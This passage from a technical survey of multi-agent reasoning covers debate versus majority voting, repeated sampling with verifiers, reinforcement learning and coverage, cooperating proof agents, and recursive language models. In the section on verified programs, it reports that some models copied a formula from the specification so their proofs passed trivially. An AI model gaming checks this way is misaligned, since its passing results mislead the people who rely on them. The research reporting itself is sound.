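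The weak point in this explanation is the theorem's assumption that copies cannot tell a correct proof from a plausible mistake. If they could, debate would help. Choi and colleagues estimated how much by using the answer key to stop any copy that had found the right answer from changing it. Five rounds of debate with Qwen then reached 82.9 percent, 6 points better than voting. Without the key, the researchers had each copy adopt the previous round's majority answer 30 percent of the time, which gave 75.8 percent, slightly below a plain vote.

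Debate can still beat a single answer because it gives each copy a second look at the question, even if the other copies' answers don't help. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this by having some copies reread only their own earlier answer. On a set of hard arithmetic word problems, a small Qwen model started at about 10 percent accuracy. Debate raised that by 16 points and rereading by 18. The two methods finished within 5 points of each other on all three tests, though debate used far more text.

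### Conditions under which debate beats a vote

The martingale result holds if a copy's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the copies it reads. Under other assumptions, the expected belief can change. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the result alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues. The theorem treats the other copies' answers as evidence about a hidden idea behind the question, and gives conditions under which debate improves on the initial vote.

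In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to create favorable conditions for debate. They drew ten answers from a model and started the debate from five chosen to be as varied as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79 to 91 percent. They also trained the copies to attach a confidence score to each answer and to take the others' scores into account. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, and the copies give them more weight, the copies' belief in the right answer rises on average from round to round.

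With both changes, debate beat voting on all eight question sets for both models tested. Most gains were between 1 and 4 points, and the largest was 7 points, on formal logic. The comparison favored debate, though, because the debaters had extra training and produced about 30 answers per question, while the voters had no extra training and gave five. The type of training also mattered, since copies of Qwen trained only to pick the best answer, without stating their confidence, scored lower on every set.

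The best evidence for untrained debate comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), which gave the methods comparable amounts of computation. The experiment tested copies of Llama 3.1 70B, about ten times as large as the models in the other experiments, on 1,000 questions from a harder version of MMLU. A single copy scored 64.3 percent. With up to 20 times as much computation, voting reached 68.7 percent, debate reached 70.0 percent, and *mixture-of-agents*, here using copies of one model, reached 71.4 percent. In mixture-of-agents, several copies each write an answer, and a second layer of copies reads all the answers and writes improved versions. After several such layers, one copy writes the final answer.

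With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so debate's lead over voting could be due to chance. The researchers also reported each method's best result among 34 settings tried on the same questions, which favors methods with more settings to adjust. Still, the pattern makes sense. Voting stopped improving at around 10 answers, which is consistent with the formula for effective votes. Mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest setting, with five copies and four layers. Unlike voting, writing a new answer from several attempts lets a copy combine the correct parts of each or prefer a minority answer with better reasons. In debate, adding copies worked better than adding rounds, which fits Choi and colleagues' findings on long discussions.

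### Making the votes less alike

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to make copies differ, but the measured gains are small. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible labels and raised the randomness of the sampling, and the nine votes were still equivalent to 2.2 independent votes after each change. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the figure to 1.9. But Kohli applied each change to all nine models at once, so the experiment didn't test whether a panel benefits when its members receive different prompts. Choi and colleagues came closer by giving five copies of Qwen different roles, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. Voting accuracy on medical questions rose from 79.4 to 82.4 percent. On school mathematics, with roles such as economist and lawyer, it stayed at about 94 percent.

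Voting among copies of one model can help when each copy gets different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. All three use the same model but give it different inputs, such as different kinds of examples. Between 24 and 30 percent of each classifier's errors were ones that neither of the others made. A majority vote was right 87.7 percent of the time, more often than any of the three alone.

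Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing models helped more than changing how the copies communicated. They estimated how many different opinions a debating group could contain, however large it grew. On their multiple-choice test of difficult subjects, the limit was about 1.2 for copies of Qwen and 1.9 for an equal mix of the three small models. On the arithmetic problems, the limits were 1.8 and 2.9. Their measure counts variety among all answers, including right ones, so a higher limit means that a group disagrees more, but not necessarily that it is right more often.

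The evidence that panels are more accurate depends on which single judge they are compared with. Pat Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of smaller, varied models were better judges than a single large model on six datasets. Kohli points out that they compared the panel with the average single judge, and that the best judge can still beat the panel when errors are highly correlated. Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee less correlated errors. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. A panel with only the best model from each of the seven families was worth 1.9 votes, less than the full panel of nine models.

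How the models write may be a better guide. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' texts together, since texts that share many patterns compress well. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated tests, correcting for wrong answers that most models tend to choose. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, shared mistakes averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Differences in the texts' meaning predicted almost nothing on their own. Even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance, and by Kohli's calculation, halving the correlation among the nine judges would make them worth only 3.5 votes,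 up from 2.2.

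## Many attempts and a way to check them

A vote discards a right answer that only a few copies find, but with a reliable check, one right attempt is enough. In *repeated sampling*, the harness runs a model on the same problem many times, with no contact between the attempts, and keeps one that a verifier accepts. In the previous section's example test, each copy answered the hard questions correctly 30 percent of the time, and a vote of 25 copies got only 1.7 percent of them right. With a perfect verifier, the same 25 copies would produce a right answer more than 99.9 percent of the time.

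### How coverage grows

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others, then $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$C = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that is correct 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of at least one correct attempt in 100, and an over 99 percent chance in 500. Averaging this chance over a set of problems gives the *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct.

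Coverage of a whole benchmark rises much more slowly. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, 256 attempts at each of the olympiad-level problems in OlympiadBench. The last column of the table shows what the formula would give if the model had the same 28.5 percent chance on every problem.

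| Attempts | Measured coverage | Coverage if all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 73.9% |
| 16 | 61.4% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 71.0% | 100% |
| 256 | 78.5% | 100% |

The gap arises because $p$ varies between problems. The first few attempts solve the easy ones, and later attempts go to problems on which the model almost always fails. Suppose the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after $k$ attempts is then

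$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

so 9 attempts leave 10 percent unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1 percent. If every problem had a success rate of one half, ten attempts would leave only 0.1 percent. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a general version. If the density of success rates near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the unsolved share falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$. With $b = 0.3$, for example, it takes ten times as many attempts to halve the number of unsolved problems. In data from small models on 128 competition problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the simple formula predicts, while the average followed the slower law.

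For some problems $p$ is zero, or too small to matter. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave eight models of the Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each of a set of programming-contest problems, and none of the models solved any. This doesn't prove that $p$ is zero, since 10,000 failures on a problem are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. In principle, a model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability would eventually write every solution. Coverage is therefore informative only for a number of attempts that someone could realistically run.

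### A weak model with 250 attempts

Repeated sampling was in use before 2024, when Brown and colleagues measured how much it improved weaker models on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Their best-known experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real requests for changes to open-source software. Each attempt was a complete agent run in which the model explored and edited the code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9 percent of the requests with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined the stronger models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43 percent.

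Even with five attempts per request, copies of DeepSeek's weaker model beat both stronger models in the same harness at a lower price, without dividing the work or communicating. They solved 29.6 percent of the requests for a total of 10.80 dollars. With one attempt per request, GPT-4o solved 24.0 percent for 39 dollars and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for 51 dollars.

These results depend on using the benchmark's own tests both to pick the winning attempt and to grade it. A developer with a new bug rarely has such tests, and other ways of picking an attempt can miss many of the right answers. On a set of mathematics problems, 100 attempts by Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, included a right answer 82.9 percent of the time, and 10,000 attempts 98.4 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers by voting and with *reward models*, models trained to score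 answers. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the success rate of the best of these methods only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

The models in these experiments are long out of date, but later ones also gain from repeated attempts. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs along with mathematical proofs that the programs meet their specifications, which the proof checker Lean then checked. With up to 16 attempts per task, Claude 4.5 Opus solved 74.1 percent of the tasks in the Verina benchmark. Success rates rose with computation across several orders of magnitude, with no sign of levelling off.

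### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose that 1 percent of attempts are right, and that the verifier accepts all of these but also 2 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted answers are right. If $f$ is the share of wrong answers that pass, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$r = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

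The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Going from one attempt to 100 raises the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer from 3 to 95 percent, but the accepted answer is still wrong two times in three. A stronger model that is right 40 percent of the time, with one attempt and no verifier, beats this system no matter how many attempts the system makes.

The rarer the right answers are, the stricter the verifier has to be. If only one attempt in 1,000 is right, 5 percent of the answers the same verifier accepts are right. If one in 100 is right, the verifier could accept only about one in 900 wrong answers for 90 percent of its accepted answers to be right. Adding a second verifier with the same 2 percent error rate would, in the one-in-100 case, raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 34 to 96 percent if the two made independent mistakes, but it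 would add nothing if both missed the same faults.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*) measured this ceiling on short Python exercises. The few tests supplied with each exercise served as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted programs were correct. One exercise asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers and still passed, because the supplied tests contained only whole numbers.

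Weaker models wrote such programs more often. For many of them, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. This seems to conflict with the result on SWE-bench Lite, but that experiment used the same tests to choose programs and to score them, so any wrong program that passed counted as a success. The 56 percent may therefore include some faulty repairs.

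Trying again can even make results worse. Stroebl and colleagues awarded one point for a correct program and deducted points for a wrong program that passed the tests. With a deduction of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though nothing was deducted for the attempts themselves. Submitting a program that passes the tests is then worthwhile only if it has at least an 80 percent chance of being correct. Easy exercises usually pass within a few attempts, so the remaining ones are mostly hard, and a program that finally passes is more likely to have done so because of a gap in the tests. As with voting, the average gets worse because the harness treats easy and hard problems alike. The experiment used simple exercises with tests written by people. Stroebl and colleagues did not establish how the result would change with tests written by models,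 but they suspected that the gap between weak and strong models could widen.

A language model can act as the verifier where no tests exist, but it may have the same blind spots as the model it checks. It can also complement a formal check by catching different faults. A proof checker guarantees that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not cover everything people wanted. Gloeckle and colleagues wanted programs that carry out a computation step by step. Some specifications already contained a formula for the result, so a model could copy the formula into its program and easily prove that the two agreed. GPT-5 solved 75.1 percent of the Verina tasks when only the proof checker evaluated its programs. The figure fell to 51.9 percent after the researchers added a language model to reject such shortcuts. Their own reading of the programs supported the stricter verdicts.

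### What sampling can reach

Repeated sampling can find only answers that a model can already produce, however rarely. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* gives a model new abilities or only makes its rare answers more common. In this training method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, typically 8 or 16, a program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Afterwards the model solves many more problems at the first try. If training adds no new abilities, enough copies of the original model (the *base model*), together with a verifier, could already solve whatever the trained model can.

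Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the first view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning had made some problems easier for the models but left them unable to solve others. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, let models solve problems that their base models could not.

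The main objection was that many attempts also produce lucky guesses. The AIME, an American mathematics contest that Yue and colleagues used, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a correct answer only if a language model also judged its reasoning sound. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

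Guessing does not explain everything. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. They also saw base models overtake trained ones on programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. But Wen and colleagues cite another group that found that a trained model kept its advantage on a newer programming benchmark, so the evidence from programming is mixed too.

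A controlled experiment suggests why the results differ. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained very small models from scratch on arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems of this length but did not increase coverage at 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, did increase coverage on longer problems, including those with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. A solution counted only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

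In 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues showed that a model can gain the ability to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others in the same training run. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Over the last three quarters of the run, average single-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, coverage on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

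*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for the losses. If 1 percent of a model's attempts at a problem are right, a group of eight attempts contains no right answer 92 percent of the time, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same weights and makes the model more likely to give its usual answers, so it can stop producing the rare right answer before training has ever rewarded it. In Zhou's experiments, keeping the model close to its original behavior on such problems preserved these answers and improved single-attempt accuracy.

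Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the loss of coverage to an earlier stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. On school mathematics, their small model's coverage at 32 attempts fell during reinforcement learning if it had gone through that stage, but rose if they skipped it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to show the base model overtaking the trained one.

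A little outside help seems to be a more dependable way to expand the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model could barely solve, or just failed to solve, in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they had the model study a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems before reinforcement learning resumed. This raised coverage at 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

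The two sides still disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, published in November 2026, concludes that this training changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. In the same month, Qu (2026) argued in *Primitives and Paths* that the dispute has no single answer, because the effect of training depends on whether the base model ever produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts and whether it can carry out each step separately. In Qu's experiments with small models, some could do every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because no attempt ever put all the steps together. They improved substantially after a few worked examples of combined steps.

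Independent copies with a verifier face the same obstacle. They can find solutions that the model sometimes produces whole, and the experiments by Yue and colleagues suggest that there are many of these. But if each copy finds only a different part of the solution, the verifier rejects every attempt.

### Attempts that share their progress

Suppose a proof has ten steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, so independent copies would write around 10,000 steps before one of them produced a correct proof. If a verifier could check each step and the harness kept the ones that passed, the copies would need to write about 20 steps. For this to work, someone has to divide the proof into steps that can be checked separately.

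Gloeckle and colleagues built a system of this kind. One agent writes a program, and the harness works out which statements must be proved to show the program meets its specification. The harness gives each statement to a different subagent and keeps every proof that Lean accepts. If a subagent decides its statement cannot be proved, it asks for a change to the program. The harness then carries over the finished proofs that still fit the new version.

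To find out when it is better to start over, the researchers gave GPT-5 tasks from Clever, another benchmark of programs with proofs. They compared one run with two separate runs that split the same number of model calls. With a single agent that writes a solution, reads the error messages and tries again, two runs did better once the budget exceeded 22 calls. With the cooperating system, one run did better up to about 1,200 calls, because starting over meant losing the proofs it had accumulated.

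This doesn't mean that the cooperating system solved more tasks. The table compares it with 16 separate runs of the single agent, each with up to 32 turns. The cooperating system could use up to 128 agents with 8 turns each, or twice as many turns in total.

| Model | Verina, separate runs | Verina, cooperating system | Clever, separate runs | Clever, cooperating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
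| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |

With three of the four models, separate runs scored 4 to 19 points higher than cooperating ones. Cooperation helped only Gemini 3 Pro, by about 2 points or less. Most tasks in these benchmarks are short enough for one agent to finish, so there is less partial progress worth saving.

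Sorting algorithms were a harder test for the cooperating system. The models often succeeded on the simpler ones when asked, but failed on Heapsort, a fast method whose correctness is difficult to prove. The researchers then divided Heapsort by hand into three routines and wrote a precise specification for each. With these, the system completed the program and its proof using Claude 4.5 Opus and 357 subagents. The researchers divided Quicksort and Mergesort the same way, but for each the system proved only two of the three routines and failed on the hardest.

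## Models that call themselves on parts of a problem

For Heapsort, people had to divide the problem before the agents could prove its parts. A model can also divide a problem itself, by passing part of it to a new copy of itself, which can then pass on a smaller part. Computer scientists call this *recursion*. Since 2025, researchers have worked out what recursion could add in principle and tested how much of that today's models achieve.

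### What one pass can compute

Language models are *transformers*, networks that process text in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, all positions in the text collect information from earlier positions at the same time. A model with 60 layers does 60 rounds of work before it produces the next token, however hard the question is.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that this confines a single pass to a class of problems called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) restates the standard definition of this class, which covers problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, but the longest path from input to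 output has to stay the same length. Such a circuit can therefore do many operations in parallel, but only a fixed number in sequence.

Suppose someone rearranges five cups a thousand times, and a model is given the list of moves. Theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that no $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuit can compute the final order for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer can do so in one pass either.

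The difficulty disappears if the model writes down the order of the cups after every move. Each token comes from a new pass through the layers, and that pass can use the tokens already written. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes $T$ intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as combining rearrangements and squaring a number repeatedly. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out the steps, but failed or needed many more layers when they didn't.

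Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it writes before answering. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can keep track of cups as they are shuffled. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. But each step takes up room in the context window, so a calculation of a million steps needs a window of at least a million tokens.

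### A stack of contexts

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, avoid this by giving the model two commands. With *call*, the model states a subproblem. The harness sets the current context aside and runs the same model in a new context containing only the subproblem. With *return*, that instance gives its answer. The harness discards the instance's working, adds the answer to the context it had set aside, and resumes there. An instance can make calls of its own, so the waiting contexts form a *stack*, and the harness always resumes the one it set aside last.

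*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computing add(square(double(2)), 1) modulo 10, which means keeping only the last digit of each result.

| Step | What the model sees | What it does | Contexts waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add(square(double(2)), 1) | calls square(double(2)) | 0 |
| 2 | square(double(2)) | calls double(2) | 1 |
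| 3 | double(2) | returns 4 | 2 |
| 4 | square(4) | gets 16, returns 6 | 1 |
| 5 | add(6, 1) | returns 7 | 0 |

At step 3 the model's context contains only double(2), which is enough to compute the answer without information about what it is for. With a single context, all of this working would still be in it at step 5. Each context belongs to a separate instance with the same weights, much like a subagent that can start its own subagents, but only one instance runs at a time.

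Yang and colleagues proved that any problem a computer can solve has a decomposition of this kind. If the input has length $n$ and the calculation takes $T$ steps, no single context has to be longer than

$$n + O(\log T),$$

where $O(\log T)$ stands for at most some constant times the logarithm of $T$. For a trillion steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 40. A model that wrote out every step in one context would need room for about a trillion tokens, so the saving is exponential.

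In a simplified version of the argument, a computer's memory is a long row of cells, and the model has to work out what cell 12 contains after step 500. The answer depends only on cells 11, 12 and 13 after step 499, so the model can ask about each of those in a new context. It repeats this back to step 0, where the answer is in the input. The saving comes from how little each context needs: the input, a cell number and a step number. The length of those numbers grows with the logarithm of $T$.

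Recursion can take an enormous amount of work. If every question leads to three more and the harness doesn't store earlier answers, a calculation of only 20 steps takes over 3 billion calls. Storing answers would avoid most of the repetition, but the basic recursive model doesn't do that. The stack of unfinished calls can also grow as deep as the calculation is long. Each call still has to fit the input it reads into its context window, so recursion alone doesn't help a model find one sentence in a book longer than that window.

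The exponential saving also requires nested calls whose depth grows with the problem. If the depth is fixed, as when a lead agent has subagents that cannot start their own, Yang and colleagues proved that the system can solve no more problems than a single agent that regularly summarizes its notes and deletes the originals. A more elaborate harness doesn't raise this limit if its contexts and depth stay within the same bounds. In this theory, the theatre's orchestrator and its five subagents have no advantage over one such agent, except that they may finish sooner.

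The researchers tested recursion on logic puzzles that list conditions and ask whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on worked examples of a standard search method. The model supposes that one statement is true, calls itself on the simpler puzzle that remains, and tries "false" if that fails. It solved 98 percent of easy puzzles and 95 percent of medium ones. On hard puzzles, which it had not seen in training, it scored 64 percent, where guessing would score 50. The much larger Qwen3-235B, with ordinary prompting, scored 88 percent on easy puzzles, 65 on medium and 51 on hard. This comparison can't separate the effect of recursion from the effect of training, because only the small model was trained on the search method.

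A second experiment did separate them. Yang and colleagues trained three copies of a tiny transformer from scratch to judge Go positions on a four-by-four board. All three learned from the same searches by an exact solver. The table shows how often each reproduced the solver's entire search on new positions, and the largest context it needed on positions like those in training.

| Method | Searches like those in training | Longer searches | Largest context |
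|---|---|---|---|
| All steps in one context | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 tokens |
| One context, erasing finished work | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 tokens |
| Recursive calls | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 tokens |

All three named the right result more than 96 percent of the time on positions like those in training. A model can often be right without a correct search, because there are only two possible results on a small board.

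### One agent with a long enough context

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) studied teams of transformers that split a long input into equal parts and exchange short messages. They measured total work (all the tokens that the agents process or write), the number of steps that must happen in sequence, and the number of messages. They concluded that one agent can reproduce whatever such a team does, with about the same total work, by playing each member in turn. The number of agents therefore doesn't change what the team can compute, although it can change how long the computation takes.

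The cups show how a team can save time. Suppose the list has a million moves and a thousand agents each take a thousand of them. Each agent works out the combined effect of its own moves without knowing where the cups started. Pairs of agents then combine their results, pairs of pairs combine theirs, and ten rounds later one agent has the answer. With $N$ moves and $w$ agents, the number of sequential steps is roughly

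$$\frac{N}{w} + \log_2 w,$$

or about 1,010 instead of a million. The agents send about a thousand messages, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that no team can do this with substantially fewer. They also proved that if a fixed number of messages is enough for a task, however long the input, then one agent could already solve it in a fixed number of steps. So a team can reduce the number of sequential steps only by communicating more.

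On some tasks, a team saves no time even with more communication. To answer "Who is the boss of the friend of George?", it has to find George's friend before it can look up that person's boss. If different agents hold the two facts, one has to wait for the other. Each further link in the question adds a message and a round, however many agents there are. By contrast, when a team looks up one fact in a long text, all the agents can search their own parts at the same time, and only the one that finds the fact needs to report it. The team can therefore handle a longer text with almost no communication, but it saves no steps, because a transformer can look up a fact in a single pass if the text fits in its context.

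With Llama 3.3 70B, the measured results mostly followed this pattern. When the task was to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones, agents that combined partial results pairwise did better than a majority vote among copies that each read the whole string, especially on long strings. On chains of lookups, the team also usually beat voting, and its lead grew with the number of links. Voting sometimes won on the shortest chains, which had four links, probably because the team could make a mistake in every round.

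The two theories are compatible because they assume different limits on context. A single agent can imitate a team only if its context can hold everything the team reads and writes. Yang and colleagues study the case where no context can be that long, and there recursion helps a great deal. With unlimited context, a single transformer writing out its steps could already solve any computable problem, so neither recursion nor a team would let it solve more. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* similarly argues that a message cannot carry more information about the answer than the full context behind it, but this too assumes an agent that can hold and use that full context.

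### Prompts that the model reads with code

Current models often can't use all of a long input, even when it fits in their context window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, a set of 20 questions about lists of 32,000 tokens. For each question, the model had to find all pairs of entries that met some condition. The lists took up less than an eighth of GPT-5's context window, but it scored 0.1 out of 100.

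Their system keeps the prompt out of the model's context. The harness stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length and opening text. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it into slices and call a language model on each slice. The code stores the results in other variables, and the model sees only a short excerpt of what the code prints. Because the calls are part of the code, a two-line loop can start thousands of them. An ordinary orchestrator has to write out each assignment, which uses up its context.

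On its own, GPT-5 scored zero on questions about collections of 1,000 documents, because the 6 to 11 million tokens didn't fit in its context window. It scored 88 percent when it could search the documents with code, and 91 percent when it could also call other models. Most of the gain came from keeping the prompt in a variable that code could search. Calling other models mattered more on OOLONG-Pairs and the original OOLONG, where the model has to classify nearly every line of a long list by meaning. Without those calls, the code has to rely on keywords.

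The table shows scores on these two tests by how many levels of calls the harness allowed. With one level, the model can call other models that only answer. With two, the models it calls can also write code and make their own calls.

| Setting | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, no calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
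| One level | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 mostly improved with more levels of calls, even though its calls went to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters, did worse on both tests with two levels than with one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to faulty code. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and adding levels means more instances write code that can fail.

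Training can reduce such mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 1,000 successful runs by Qwen3-Coder on unrelated tasks. Its scores in the recursive harness rose by a median of 28 percent, and it came close to GPT-5 alone on three of the tests. But GPT-5's scores were easy to approach on those tests, which it either could not read in full or barely answered, and Qwen3-8B had learned its way of dividing tasks from a model 60 times its size.

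### When more calls make things worse

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of this work with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and added a second level of calls. On OOLONG, DeepSeek's score fell from 42.1 with one level to 33.7 with two, and Kimi's fell from 60 to 55. With no harness, Kimi had scored 86.6, and DeepSeek had scored zero, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

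The harness lowered accuracy even on an easy task, finding a "magic number" hidden in a long text. DeepSeek answered all 20 questions correctly alone, but only 85 percent with one level of self-calls and 70 percent with two, while the average time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. In one run with two levels, it ignored the text and listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable.

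Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions. The drops on OOLONG from one level to two are therefore less than two questions each and could easily be due to chance. The loss from using the harness at all is clearer, at about five questions for Kimi on OOLONG and six for DeepSeek with two levels on the hidden numbers.

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, also doubt that recursive calls account for most of the benefit. In their tests, GPT-5 did better without the calls on two of three benchmarks, while Qwen3-Coder did better with them on all three. On the benchmark about large bodies of code, the results for both models are the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found, but it has only 50 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 13 points. They have stronger evidence that recursion often lowers accuracy when the input fits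 in the model's context window.

Gains were larger when the model wrote eight different programs for each question. The harness kept the programs that gave the most common answer, then chose one of them, favoring high model confidence and short output. This is a form of voting among programs that each examine the text differently. With Qwen3-Coder, it raised accuracy on the document collections from 37 to 60 percent but required many more model calls.

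### Problems longer than those in training

Isolated contexts may have a further benefit that has nothing to do with the size of the window. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on expressions like the one in the example. One model learned from the whole calculation in a single context, and the other from the same calculation one subproblem at a time. On new expressions of the kind used in training, the recursive model needed somewhat fewer examples, but with enough data both were nearly perfect. On longer calculations they came apart:

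| Length of calculation, relative to the training limit | Isolated contexts | One context |
|---|---|---|
| Half the limit to the limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Up to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

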